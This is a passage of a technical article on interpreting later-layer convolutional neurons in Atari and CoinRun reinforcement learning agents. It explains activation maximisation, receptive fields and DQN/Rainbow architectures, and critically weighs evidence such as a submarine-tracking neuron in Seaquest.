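# Interpretable features in the later convolutional layers of deep reinforcement learning agents

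## Game-playing agents, convolutional layers and synthesised inputs

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks to act by rewarding them for good outcomes. Video games are the classic testbed. The network, called an agent, receives the pixels of the screen, picks a joystick move, and gets a reward when the score rises. No one labels the shapes on the screen as enemies or scenery. The agent processes the pixels through several convolutional layers before it picks a move. The first layer scans the picture for local patterns, and each later layer scans the output of the one before. A feature is a property of the input that part of the network responds to. Researchers call a feature interpretable when a person can recognise and name the property, such as a submarine or the left end of a platform.

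The first layer takes pixels as input, so people can often read its weights as small pictures. Later layers take the output of other layers as input, so researchers depend on indirect evidence: images synthesised to excite a neuron, real game frames that excite it, comparisons between agents with different training, and deliberate changes to the network. What would this evidence have to show to justify saying that a later-layer neuron "detects" something?

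Petroski Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report a neuron in the last convolutional layer of one agent that follows the player's submarine around the screen, and they call it a sub-detecting neuron. That name could mean only that the neuron's activity peaks where the submarine is, in the frames the researchers looked at. It could also make the stronger claim that the submarine itself activates the neuron, rather than something that usually appears with it, or that the agent's moves depend on the neuron's activity. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the example of a neuron that fires for a photograph of a bird on a branch. The photograph alone does not show whether the neuron responds to the bird or to the branch.

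### How an agent learns from reward

Most work on Atari agents follows an arrangement that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out for games of the Atari 2600 console. At each step the agent chooses one of the legal moves, an emulator advances the game, and the agent receives a new image and a reward equal to the change in score. A move may pay off only much later, so training aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards with distant ones discounted by a factor γ per step:

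$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

A point that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point when γ = 0.99 and about 0.90 when γ = 0.999. The value function is the agent's estimate of the future return from the current state.

DQN, the deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues, has one output for each action. That output estimates the return from taking the action now and playing as well as possible afterwards, a quantity known as an action value or Q-value. Training moves each estimate towards a target that combines the reward *r* just received with the best Q-value in the next state *s′*:

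$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Suppose the network estimates a Q-value of 0.50 for moving left, the move brings no reward, and the best Q-value in the next state is 0.80. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.792, and training adjusts the weights to raise the estimate towards it. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the target, and its gradient reaches every layer, including the convolutional ones. During play, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except for some random moves that keep it exploring.

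Rainbow and Ape-X are later variants of DQN. Rainbow uses many outputs to approximate a distribution of possible returns, so a single output neuron may represent one low-reward outcome instead of an action's average return. Ape-X splits the end of the network into two fully connected streams. In the version that Petroski Such and colleagues trained, 384 copies of the agent gathered experience in parallel.

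Policy-gradient methods such as A2C, IMPALA and PPO train the network to output a probability for each action. After a stretch of play, training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. The expectation comes from an additional output that estimates the value function, so researchers can also trace these agents' reward forecasts back to the convolutional layers. PPO adds a limit on how far one update can shift the probabilities.

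Evolutionary search does not use backpropagated gradients. The genetic algorithm (GA) that Petroski Such and colleagues ran scores 1,000 networks on their play, keeps the best 20, and fills the next generation with copies of these with small random changes to their weights. Evolution strategies (ES) start from one network, score thousands of randomly perturbed copies, and shift the network's weights towards the perturbations that scored well.

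None of these methods specifies what the convolutional layers should represent. Mnih and colleagues gave their network the video input, the reward, a signal for the end of a game and the set of possible actions, with no labels for objects. A neuron that tracks submarines can arise only because tracking submarines helps the agent to predict or collect reward, and how much it helps depends on how the agent has learned to play. In the submarine game Seaquest, all the A2C, GA and ES agents that Petroski Such and colleagues compared dived to the bottom and shot fish until their oxygen ran out, while the value-based agents learned more sophisticated play. An agent that never resurfaces has little use for a neuron that monitors the oxygen meter, so the absence of such a neuron would not be surprising.

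### Filters, channels and the ReLU

A filter is a small grid of weights. A convolutional layer places the filter over one patch of its input, multiplies each input value by the weight that lies on it, and adds up the products. It then moves the filter along and repeats the sum until it has covered the whole input. The distance of each move is the stride. Here is a filter of 2×2 weights on a patch of screen three pixels high and four wide, with 0 for black, 1 for white and a stride of 1:

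```
input        filter     sums        after ReLU
0 1 1 0      -1  1      2  0  -2    2  0  0
0 1 1 0      -1  1      2  0  -2    2  0  0
0 1 1 0
```

The patch contains a white vertical bar. At the bar's left edge the negative weights lie on black pixels and the positive ones on white, and the sum is 2. Inside the bar the products cancel. At the right edge the sum is −2. The layer then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. What remains is a map that is positive only where the picture changes from dark to bright, and one could reasonably call this filter a detector of left edges. (Real filters also add a constant, the bias, which is zero here.)

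Each filter produces a map called a channel, so a layer with 32 filters produces 32 channels. Each filter in the next layer takes all 32 as input, with a separate grid of weights for each. Channels keep the layout of the picture, so activity at the top left of a channel comes from somewhere near the top left of the screen. This makes it possible to watch a channel while the input changes. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) did this with an image classifier and a webcam. They found a channel in the fifth convolutional layer that responded to human and animal faces, although "face" was not one of the classes the network had learned to distinguish.

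Strictly, a "neuron" is one unit, which in a convolutional layer is one filter at one position. Petroski Such and colleagues use the word for the whole filter, so the third neuron of a layer is its third filter, wherever on the screen it responds. From here on, the word has this wider meaning in convolutional layers, except where a single position matters.

### Two networks and four games

Most of the evidence about later layers in game-playing agents comes from two networks. The Atari network comes from DQN, which had two convolutional layers in its 2013 version and three in a 2015 version; *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists the layer sizes. It remains a standard design, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still uses it as the example of an Atari agent. Petroski Such and colleagues used its convolutional layers for all seven of the algorithms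 in their collection, across 55 games. The CoinRun network is a simplified version of the network introduced with IMPALA. Its designers cut the number of convolutional layers from twelve to five and removed the shortcuts that let information skip a layer, hoping to make the network easier to interpret. They trained it with PPO for about two billion time steps.

| | Atari network | CoinRun network |
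|---|---|---|
| Input | four stacked 84×84 grey frames | one 64×64 colour frame |
| Convolutional layers | 32 filters of 8×8, stride 4; 64 of 4×4, stride 2; 64 of 3×3, stride 1 | 1a: 16 filters of 7×7; 2a, 2b, 3a and 4a: 32 filters of 5×5 each |
| Pooling | none | after 1a, 2b, 3a and 4a |
| Fully connected layers before the output | 512 units | 256 units, then 512 |
| Output | depends on the algorithm; in DQN, one Q-value per action | one value estimate and nine action scores |

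Pooling merges each 2×2 block of a channel into one number, which halves the channel's height and width. The Atari network instead uses large strides to shrink its maps to 20×20, then 9×9, then 7×7 positions. The next layer is fully connected, so each of its units receives every activation from the layer below. This layer has about 1.6 million weights, while the three convolutional layers have about 78,000 in total, so a complete account of the convolutional filters would still leave out most of the network's weights.

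The two networks also receive information about motion differently. A single frame does not show which way a ball is flying, so the Atari network receives the current frame and the three before it, in grey and reduced from the console's 210×160 pixels. The CoinRun network receives only one frame and has no memory, so the game paints two small squares in the top left corner whose shades encode the player's horizontal and vertical speed.

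Seaquest, Pong and Freeway are Atari games with fixed graphics and much the same scene each time they are played. In Seaquest the player steers a submarine, shoots fish while avoiding being hit, and has to surface from time to time for oxygen. Pong is table tennis with two paddles and a ball. In Freeway a chicken crosses a road with many lanes of traffic. CoinRun is a platform game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the far end of the level. The program builds every level at random, which is called procedural generation, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few layouts. The coin is the only reward, so the agent's value function amounts to an estimate of the chance, discounted for delay, that it will finish the level.

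### Activation maximisation

Neuroscientists have long studied brain cells by searching for the stimulus that excites each one most. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at a particular position and angle. The search can be more direct in an artificial network, because its weights are known and a computer can calculate how each pixel affects each neuron.

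Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, turned that search into an optimisation problem and named it activation maximisation. With the network's weights held fixed, they looked for the image that most activates the chosen neuron among all images of the same overall magnitude. Without such a limit, the search could often raise the activation just by increasing the contrast of a pattern that already activates the neuron. They used non-convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits and 12×12-pixel patches of photographs, not agents, and nine random starts on these small inputs mostly led to the same pattern. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) is among the papers that later applied the method to image classifiers.

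On larger networks a limit on magnitude is not enough. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that strongly activates the "bell pepper" output of a classifier and looks to a person like coloured noise. Later versions therefore subtract a penalty *R*(*x*), which grows as the image takes on properties that the researcher wants to exclude:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\,\bigl(a(x) - R(x)\bigr)$$

A common choice for *R* is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images. Another is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute pixel values, which pushes a pixel to zero unless it contributes to the activation. Researchers can also regularise by altering the image slightly between steps, as Yosinski and colleagues did by blurring it. Petroski Such and colleagues mostly used jitter, a random shift of a few pixels, because a pattern that survives the shifts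 is less likely to depend on exact pixel positions. For some images they added total variation and L1 penalties.

For a neuron in the Atari network the procedure runs as follows.

1. Freeze the trained weights and choose the neuron. The objective can be its activation at one position or over its whole channel.
2. Fill four 84×84 frames with random noise.
3. Shift the frames by a few random pixels.
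4. Run them through the network, read off the activation and subtract the penalty.
5. Compute the gradient, which gives for each of the 28,224 pixel values the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the result.
6. Change all the pixels by a small step along the gradient.
7. Repeat from step 3 until the activation has levelled off or a set number of steps has passed. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use 1,000.

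Steps 4 to 6 are like ordinary neural network training, except that the image changes and the weights stay fixed. Depending on where it starts, the search can stop at an image that no small change improves, even though a quite different image would activate the neuron more. It can also stall if the starting noise leaves the neuron's sum below zero. The ReLU then outputs zero, and small changes to the pixels don't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and can't guide the search. Erhan and colleagues maximised the sum before the nonlinearity, which avoids this problem at the chosen neuron but not in the layers beneath it.

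The synthesised input for an Atari agent is a set of four pictures, one for each input frame. A shape that appears in only some of them may indicate that the neuron responds to blinking or movement, which a single picture could not show.

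## Why first-layer filters can be read from their weights and later ones cannot

For a neuron in the first layer, nobody has to run this search, because algebra gives the answer. Call the pixel values under the filter *x*₁ to *xₙ* and the weights that lie on them *w*₁ to *wₙ*. Before the ReLU, the neuron computes

$$a(x) = w \cdot x + b = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n + b$$

The bias *b* adds the same amount for every input, so the best input is the one with the largest *w·x*. The comparison is again among inputs of the same length, here called ρ. For these,

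$$w \cdot x = \|w\|\,\rho\,\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the input and the weights, both treated as vectors. The cosine is largest when the angle is zero, which means that the input is proportional to the weights:

$$x^{*} = \rho\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

A picture of a first-layer filter also shows the input that activates it most strongly, apart from the contrast. Erhan and colleagues start from this fact when they introduce activation maximisation. Applying a ReLU to the filter's output does not change which input activates it most strongly.

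The left-edge filter from the earlier example has weights −1, 1, −1, 1 and length 2. An input equal to the filter gives a sum of 4, while a uniformly white patch, which also has length 2, gives 0. Real pixels cannot be negative. If they range from 0 to 1, the best patch is black wherever a weight is negative and white wherever it is positive, and the sum is 2. Weights of 0.1 and 1 would both give a white pixel, so this patch shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes.

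The weights also determine the response to every other patch. Raising pixel *i* by 0.1 changes the sum by 0.1 × *wᵢ*, whatever the other pixels are. In later layers, the effect of changing one pixel can depend on the others.

A first-layer filter in the Atari network has 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 weights, one for each pixel of an 8×8 patch in each of the four frames. Uber's *Creating a Zoo of Atari-Playing Agents* (2019), a plain-language account of the work by Petroski Such and colleagues, shows each filter as a row of four small pictures, with the weights for the oldest frame on the left and those for the current frame on the right.

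### What a third-layer weight multiplies

A third-layer filter in the same network has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights, each of which multiplies an activation in a second-layer channel. If the weights are drawn as 64 pictures of nine squares each, a bright square in the seventeenth picture means only that activity in channel 17, at that position, raises the sum. Relating this to pixels requires knowing what raises channel 17, and that channel's filter has 512 weights that act on the 32 channels of the first layer.

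Without the ReLUs, reading a later neuron's filter from the weights would be tedious but possible. A weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum, so one could multiply the weights along every route from a pixel to the neuron, add up the products, and draw the total for each pixel. The result would be one large filter, as readable as those in the first layer. With ReLUs, whether a unit passes on a signal depends on the picture on the screen. The active units still combine into a single effective filter for any one picture, but a different picture can switch some units off and others on, which changes the filter.

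Erhan and colleagues tried a shortcut from earlier research that ignores this complication. It draws a second-layer unit as a weighted sum of the first-layer filters that feed it, using the connection strengths as weights. They kept only the 100 strongest connections, a number they chose by eye. On handwritten digits, the sums seemed to contain only parts of the patterns that activation maximisation found, although the researchers had no objective measure for comparing the pictures.

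They also found that the appearance of the first layer is a poor guide to the second. One of their networks, trained on patches of photographs, had first-layer filters without the clean, localised stripes that researchers expect from a good model of natural images. Someone who inspected only those filters might have dismissed the network, but its second layer contained units whose synthesised inputs were striped edge patterns and gratings.

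### How much of the screen reaches one activation

Depth also enlarges the receptive field, the part of the screen that can influence an activation. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives a formula for its width *r* after *L* layers:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\, s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{l-1}$$

Here *k* is the width of a layer's window and *s* its stride. The product of the earlier strides is the distance, in screen pixels, between neighbouring positions in the layer's input. Each layer widens the receptive field by (*k* − 1) times that distance. Pooling counts as a layer with *k* = 2 and *s* = 2. The CoinRun network's convolutions have *s* = 1.

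| Layer | Window width | Pixels between neighbouring inputs | Width of receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, first | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Atari, second | 4 | 4 | 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 |
| Atari, third | 3 | 8 | 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 |
| CoinRun, 1a | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| pooling | 2 | 1 | 7 + 1 × 1 = 8 |
| CoinRun, 2a | 5 | 2 | 8 + 4 × 2 = 16 |
| CoinRun, 2b | 5 | 2 | 16 + 4 × 2 = 24 |
| pooling | 2 | 2 | 24 + 1 × 2 = 26 |
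| CoinRun, 3a | 5 | 4 | 26 + 4 × 4 = 42 |
| pooling | 2 | 4 | 42 + 1 × 4 = 46 |
| CoinRun, 4a | 5 | 8 | 46 + 4 × 8 = 78 |

The strides of 4, 2 and 1 fit the map sizes of the Atari network. Its third layer has seven positions across, spaced 8 pixels apart and each covering a width of 36 pixels, so together they span the 84-pixel width of the screen (6 × 8 + 36 = 84).

One activation in that layer can depend on a patch of 36 × 36 pixels, about 18 per cent of the screen, in each of four frames. That is 5,184 pixel values, compared with 256 for a first-layer filter. In Seaquest, a patch this size can contain more than one object. In CoinRun, the receptive field of layer 2b covers a little over a third of the screen's width. The field of layer 4a is wider than the 64-pixel screen, so every pixel can influence an activation near the middle of that layer.

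Some pixels in a receptive field matter far more than others, and a pixel's position affects how strongly it can act even before the weights are considered. In the Atari network, a pixel in the corner of the 36×36 field reaches the third-layer activation through a single chain of positions. A pixel near the centre has 16 such chains because it lies under several overlapping windows at each stage.

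### A neuron with two opposite best inputs

Two pixels are enough to show what the ReLUs do to the idea of a best input. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let a second-layer neuron compute

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) - 0.5\bigr)$$

The first layer has two hidden units. One responds when the left pixel is brighter, and the other responds when the right one is. The second layer adds their outputs with weights (1, 1) and a bias of −0.5.

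| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Sum before the last ReLU | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |

The neuron responds to a strong difference between the two pixels, whichever is brighter. Its two best inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are negative images of each other. Neither can be read from its weights, (1, 1). Adding up the first-layer filters as a shortcut gives (1, −1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 0), a blank picture.

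Pixels no longer contribute independently either. Brightening the left pixel raises *h* when the input is (0.8, 0.1) and lowers it when the input is (0.1, 0.8), so no fixed weight could describe that pixel's effect. The neuron is still easy to describe in words, as a detector of contrast between neighbouring pixels. Some of the later-layer units that Erhan and colleagues examined reminded them of complex cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to an edge over a range of positions.

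### What the example implies for synthesis

A search that climbs the gradient ends at (1, 0) if it starts from (0.9, 0.2), and at (0, 1) if it starts from (0.2, 0.9). Both results are correct, but someone who saw only the first would conclude that the neuron detects a bright left pixel. The search cannot move from three quarters of random starting points, because *h* is flat at zero whenever the two pixels differ by less than 0.5. Maximising the sum before the last ReLU lets the search move from every start except those with exactly equal pixels, where both hidden units are also at zero.

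When different starting points lead to different images, Erhan and colleagues suggest showing them all, keeping the one with the highest activation, or averaging them. In the two-pixel case, the average is (0.5, 0.5), a uniform grey that does not activate the neuron. The two images activate it equally, so keeping only one would be an arbitrary choice, and only showing both would describe the neuron correctly.

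*Diverse feature visualizations* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method for this purpose, which optimises a batch of images together so that they activate the chosen unit and differ from one another. In the example, it should return both inputs. The method is meant to reveal invariances, the changes to an image that leave a unit's response unchanged, which a single synthesised image cannot show.

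How often real neurons have several optima has to be tested by experiment. The agreement between random starts that Erhan and colleagues reported no longer held when they enlarged the photographic patches to 20×20 pixels. They suspected that the larger patches' greater complexity was the cause, and hoped that convolutional networks would do better. A third-layer Atari neuron at one position depends on 5,184 pixel values, about thirteen times as many as there are in a 20×20 patch. This makes a single run weak evidence, though it doesn't prove that the neuron's search has many endpoints.

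The gradient also depends on the earlier layers. For each pixel, it is the sum over all routes from that pixel to the chosen neuron, where each route contributes the product of its weights, or zero if any unit along it is off. A pixel at the centre of a third-layer receptive field has 16 chains of positions to the neuron, and each chain can pass through any of 32 first-layer and 64 second-layer channels, giving 32,768 routes. The synthesised picture therefore reflects the first-layer filters and the layout of the strides as well as the neuron under study.

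Strides can leave visible traces in synthesised images. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) blurred, rescaled and shifted their images during synthesis, but could not fully remove a high-frequency pattern that they attributed to the strides. A reader could mistake such a pattern for a feature of the game.

### First-layer filters in trained agents

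Image classifiers nearly always develop first-layer filters that resemble Gabor patches, which are a few parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the border. Each filter responds to edges at one angle. Petroski Such and colleagues looked for such filters in their Atari agents. The agents trained with gradients sometimes developed filters resembling edge detectors, but these were never as crisp as those in classifiers. The researchers suggest that Atari screens may lack the visual complexity of photographs.

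The filters' structure seems to come from successful learning. DQN and A2C often fail to learn the game Venture, and their filters there looked more like random ones. But the evolved agents had irregular filters even when they played about as well as the agents trained with gradients.

One possible reason is that the two kinds of training change the weights differently. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so a gradient tends to push neighbouring weights in similar directions, whereas evolutionary search begins with independent random changes to each weight. Whatever the cause, the algebra also applies to an evolved filter, so its weights are an exact picture of its best input, though a person may not be able to name what the picture shows.

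The synthesised inputs for first-layer neurons of DQN and Rainbow agents in Seaquest also resembled edge detectors. The weights in this layer already show what the neurons detect, so the match is modest evidence that the synthesis works, but it is little evidence that the method works in deeper layers.

The first-layer weights also differ between the four frames. Petroski Such and colleagues averaged the absolute size of the weights for each frame, over a sample of games with three runs per algorithm. The weights were larger for the present frame than for past frames in Ape-X, Rainbow, DQN and A2C, but not in GA or ES. ES training included a penalty on large weights, so such a penalty alone cannot explain the difference. Petroski Such and colleagues suggest that the present frame has more influence on the gradients that come from reward.

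Uber describes the gradient-trained networks as more attentive to the present. The size of a first-layer weight is only indirect evidence for that, because later layers can amplify a weak signal. Some outside support comes from Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin, who in 2016 used an information-theoretic measure to identify eight games in which DQN's actions depend on memory. Petroski Such and colleagues ranked the games by the size of DQN's weights on the three past frames relative to its weights on the present frame. Counting only games that both studies covered, the eight included three of the top four in this ranking and six of the top twelve.

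Judging by eye whether a filter has structure is unreliable, and Dai and colleagues proposed a number for it. They studied simulated robot arms that learned, with PPO, to reach a target seen through a camera. Half of the 40 agents trained with domain randomisation, in which the colours and textures of everything except the target changed at every step. The measure, power spectral entropy, takes a filter, subtracts its mean, and splits it by a Fourier transform into waves of different frequencies and directions. If *pᵢ* is the share of the filter's power in wave *i*, the entropy is

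$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

In an 8×8 filter, a single regular wave of stripes has all its power in two entries of the Fourier transform, which gives an entropy of about 0.69. The power of random weights is spread widely, so their entropy is close to the maximum of log 64, about 4.16.

Randomisation lowered the entropy, mainly in the first layer. The cumulative distributions for agents with and without it differed by up to 25 percentage points in the first layer but by only 4 in the second. The synthesised images were consistent with this. The first-layer filters of randomised agents looked more like high-contrast edge detectors, while those of the other agents were simpler and more colourful.

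The measure's inventors acknowledge that a filter that responds to one small spot may be useful but still scores like noise, because its spectrum is also nearly flat. Dai and colleagues agree with Petroski Such and colleagues that agents can perform well with filters that have no evident spatial structure, so high entropy should not count as a sign that a filter does nothing.

A first-layer filter can matter to an agent even if its synthesised image looks empty. In one of the robot-arm agents, several first-layer filters appeared to be dead, and the image for one of them was almost black. When Dai and colleagues set that filter's output to zero, the agent's success rate fell from 81 to 72 per cent. They concluded that activation maximisation cannot show how important a filter is. A black image could come from a filter with only negative weights, because their procedure kept pixel values between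 0 and 1, and within those limits a black patch activates such a filter most. If its bias is positive, the filter responds to darkness and stops responding as the patch brightens, which could be useful to an agent.

### A location anchor and a blinking detector

Even when a filter's weights are easy to read, they show only which pixel pattern it responds to, not what that pattern represents in the game. Petroski Such and colleagues give two examples from the first layer of a Rainbow agent playing Seaquest. They ran the agent, recorded each filter's activations, and found the parts of the screen that produced the highest ones.

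One of the two filters always reached its maximum at the same place on the screen. The paper suggests that it may serve as an anchor, a fixed point that later filters use to locate other things. The filter's weights alone could not have revealed where it would peak, because the layer applies them at every position. It peaks in one place because Seaquest's fixed scenery contains the matching pattern there. With different scenery, the same filter could peak somewhere else or in several places. The fixed location of the peak also does not establish that later layers use the signal as an anchor.

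The other filter responded to blinking objects. A filter with weights of opposite sign on different frames would respond this way, so one could in principle recognise a blink detector from the four small pictures of its weights. In Seaquest, the oxygen meter blinks when it runs low, and the submarine can blink before the oxygen is gone, so Petroski Such and colleagues describe the filter both as a detector of blinking objects and as an oxygen detector.

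Unlike a detector of low oxygen, a detector of blinking would also respond to a harmless object that blinked in the same way. An 8×8 patch has little room for context that could distinguish the two cases, so it is safer to describe the filter as a detector of blinking. The filter may still give the agent useful information about oxygen in the ordinary game, where blinking and low oxygen occur together.

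## What synthesised inputs show in Atari and CoinRun agents

Petroski Such and colleagues synthesised inputs for later-layer neurons in several Atari agents and saw fragments of the games in some of the images. In 2020, the researchers who designed the CoinRun network tried the same method and got clouds of colour. None of their adjustments produced anything recognisable.

### Making the Atari images

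Petroski Such and colleagues used Lucid, an open-source library for visualising neural networks. They published code, with worked examples, that lets Lucid handle an Atari agent like any other network that takes images as input. They applied it to DQN and Rainbow agents with trained weights from Dopamine, a Google package of reinforcement-learning agents. Dopamine included only the final weights, so the images cannot show how a feature developed during training. The code would also work for the other algorithms in the collection, but they published a synthesised input for only one other agent, the Ape-X agent with the submarine neuron.

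Each search started from four noise frames, mostly with jitter as the only regularisation. Where the researchers added the total-variation and L1 penalties, the two together take this form for a single frame, at their simplest:

$$R(x) = \lambda_{TV} \sum_{i,j} \bigl( |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}| \bigr) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i,j} |x_{i,j}|$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is the pixel in row *i* and column *j*, and the two λs set the strength of each penalty.

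Because of the strides, neighbouring third-layer positions lie 8 pixels apart on the screen, so an object can line up with this grid in 8 × 8 = 64 ways. The search may find a pattern that activates the neuron in only one of these alignments. Jitter prevents this by requiring the pattern to activate the neuron in several alignments, which is closer to what happens in play, where the submarine moves across the grid.

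Penalising total variation discourages fine detail. A row of four pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has three jumps and a total variation of 3, while the row 0, 0, 1, 1 has one jump and a total variation of 1. If both rows activate the neuron equally, the penalised search favours the second. This suppresses noise, but it also produces smooth blobs when the neuron would respond just as well to a rougher pattern.

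With the L1 penalty, a pixel ends up dark unless brightening it raises the activation by more than λ₁ per unit of brightness, so pixels that contribute weakly disappear along with irrelevant ones.

Neither penalty contains information about submarines or paddles, so a recognisable shape in the synthesised input must come from the network's weights or the viewer's imagination.

### Third-layer neurons in Seaquest and Pong

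Petroski Such and colleagues synthesised inputs for the first four of the 64 third-layer neurons in each of the two Seaquest agents. Both agents' neurons seemed to respond to particular styles of object, combinations of objects, and animation such as blinking. A combination of objects would rarely fit into the 8×8 patch that a first-layer filter covers, so one would hope to find this kind of feature in deeper layers.

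The synthesised image for Rainbow's first neuron contains objects that blink from frame to frame. The researchers compared it with the pieces of real game frames that activated the neuron most strongly, which showed the submarine blinking and about to explode because its oxygen had run out. Both methods suggest that blinking matters, but neither shows whether the blinking object has to be a submarine. A first-layer filter in a Rainbow agent responded to blinking objects in general, and the third-layer neuron could be passing on a similar signal. Testing the neuron on another object that blinks in the same way would help to settle this, but the researchers report no such test.

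In real frames, Rainbow's third neuron responded most when the submarine was close to the top border of the water, but Petroski Such and colleagues could not interpret its synthesised input. Someone with just that image could only have guessed what the neuron responded to.

The feature in the real frames is a relation between the submarine and the surface, which may be part of the difficulty. A neuron that adds up evidence for a submarine-like shape and evidence for a horizontal border can reach a high activation from many copies of both, scattered in an arrangement that never occurs in the game, and nothing in the search favours the real arrangement.

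Interpretation worked for one of these two neurons and failed for the other. The researchers do not report how many of the eight Seaquest images they could interpret.

For Pong, Petroski Such and colleagues again took the first four third-layer neurons of each agent. The DQN and Rainbow images looked alike, with vertical lines and smaller objects that resembled balls. The lines could depict paddles, which are upright bars in Pong, but any neuron that combines several first-layer detectors of vertical edges would be expected to produce similar lines. A search can also easily produce small blobs, particularly under a smoothness penalty. Petroski Such and colleagues called the images evocative and said that they needed further exploration, but published no matching pieces of real frames.

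### The submarine neuron

Uber's account of the project also includes a synthesised input for the submarine neuron in the third layer of an Ape-X agent. The researchers had already seen this neuron's activation follow the submarine in recordings of play and had checked which parts of real frames activated it most. The synthesised input is a screen covered with blobs that resemble submarines. When the researchers fed this image back into the agent, the neuron was highly active across its entire activation map.

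This repetition is expected in a convolutional layer. If the search maximises the activity of the whole channel, it does best by placing a good pattern under all 49 positions of the filter. Seaquest never shows a screen full of the player's submarines, so the image shows a pattern that strongly activates the channel rather than a scene from the game.

High activity across the map is also less informative than it might seem, because the search changed the pixels to raise this neuron's activation. Feeding the image back in only confirms that the search succeeded. The activity would have been much the same if the blobs had not resembled anything.

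The blobs' resemblance to submarines would have been surprising if the neuron had been responding to the seabed or to the bubbles of some other animation. The image therefore supports the claim that the submarine's own appearance activates the neuron, although the people who judged the resemblance already expected to see a submarine. Uber describes each piece of evidence about this neuron as anecdotal on its own, and bases its confidence on the agreement between the pieces.

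### Fully connected and output neurons

A fully connected unit has a separate weight for each position in the third layer's maps, so it can respond differently to the top and bottom of the screen. The layout of its synthesised input may therefore be meaningful, unlike that of the tiled submarines.

For Freeway, Petroski Such and colleagues synthesised inputs for the first three of these units in a DQN agent and a Rainbow agent. One of the six images, from the Rainbow agent, appeared to contain features of the road's lanes. They took this as a sign that the Rainbow agent attends to something critical in the game.

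The lanes in Freeway stay in place, so a unit that responded only to their outlines would have nearly the same activity in every frame and could not help the agent decide when to move the chicken. If the unit is useful, it more likely responds to something that changes within the lanes, such as the positions of the cars. The synthesised image may contain both patterns, and a person could easily notice the lane outlines first.

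The clearest contrast between Rainbow and DQN was in the output neurons for Seaquest. Maximising Rainbow's first output neuron produced an image that seemed to show interpretable features, including the location of the submarine and the seabed. Neither maximising nor minimising DQN's Q-values gave a readable image.

The two neurons represent different quantities, because Rainbow outputs a probability for each return in a fixed list, ordered from low to high. If the list contains only −10, 0 and 10, and one action has the probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the average return is −1 + 0 + 3 = 2. A DQN agent would output only this average for the action, whereas Rainbow outputs all three probabilities, starting with the probability of −10. Maximising that first output therefore means searching for a screen on which the worst outcome is likely, which is why Petroski Such and colleagues describe the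 image as a low-reward scenario.

They do not explain why this image was easier to read. One possibility is that a very poor outcome in Seaquest is associated with a few specific situations, while a high average return can come from many mixtures of fish, oxygen and position. Another is that Rainbow had learned better features. The experiment used only one output neuron per agent, so it cannot separate these explanations or rule out chance.

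Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also found that images optimised for a DQN agent bore little resemblance to the game. They started with an optimisation method developed for image classifiers, then tried total variation, Gaussian blur, random jitter, rotation, scaling and cropping, with similarly poor results. In their view, an Atari agent's features are not complex enough for the search to reconstruct meaningful frames. They concluded that common visualisation techniques do not transfer directly to reinforcement learning, and restricted the search with a generative prior, a trained image generator whose output resembles real frames.

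Their conclusion is broader than their evidence supports. They describe the failed images as maximising "the class", the term for a classifier's output, so their targets were probably the agent's outputs. For outputs, their result agrees with the DQN result of Petroski Such and colleagues. It has less bearing on the third convolutional layer, where each neuron covers only part of the screen and there is no reason to expect its best input to look like a complete frame. Their DQN agent had also trained for only two million steps, and it might have developed richer features with longer training.

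### How much weight the Atari images can bear

| Game | Layer | Agents | Neurons examined per agent | Neurons in the layer | Published comparison with real frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | third convolutional | DQN, Rainbow | 4 | 64 | for two Rainbow neurons |
| Seaquest | third convolutional | Ape-X | 1 | 64 | yes |
| Pong | third convolutional | DQN, Rainbow | 4 | 64 | none |
| Freeway | first fully connected | DQN, Rainbow | 3 | 512 | none |
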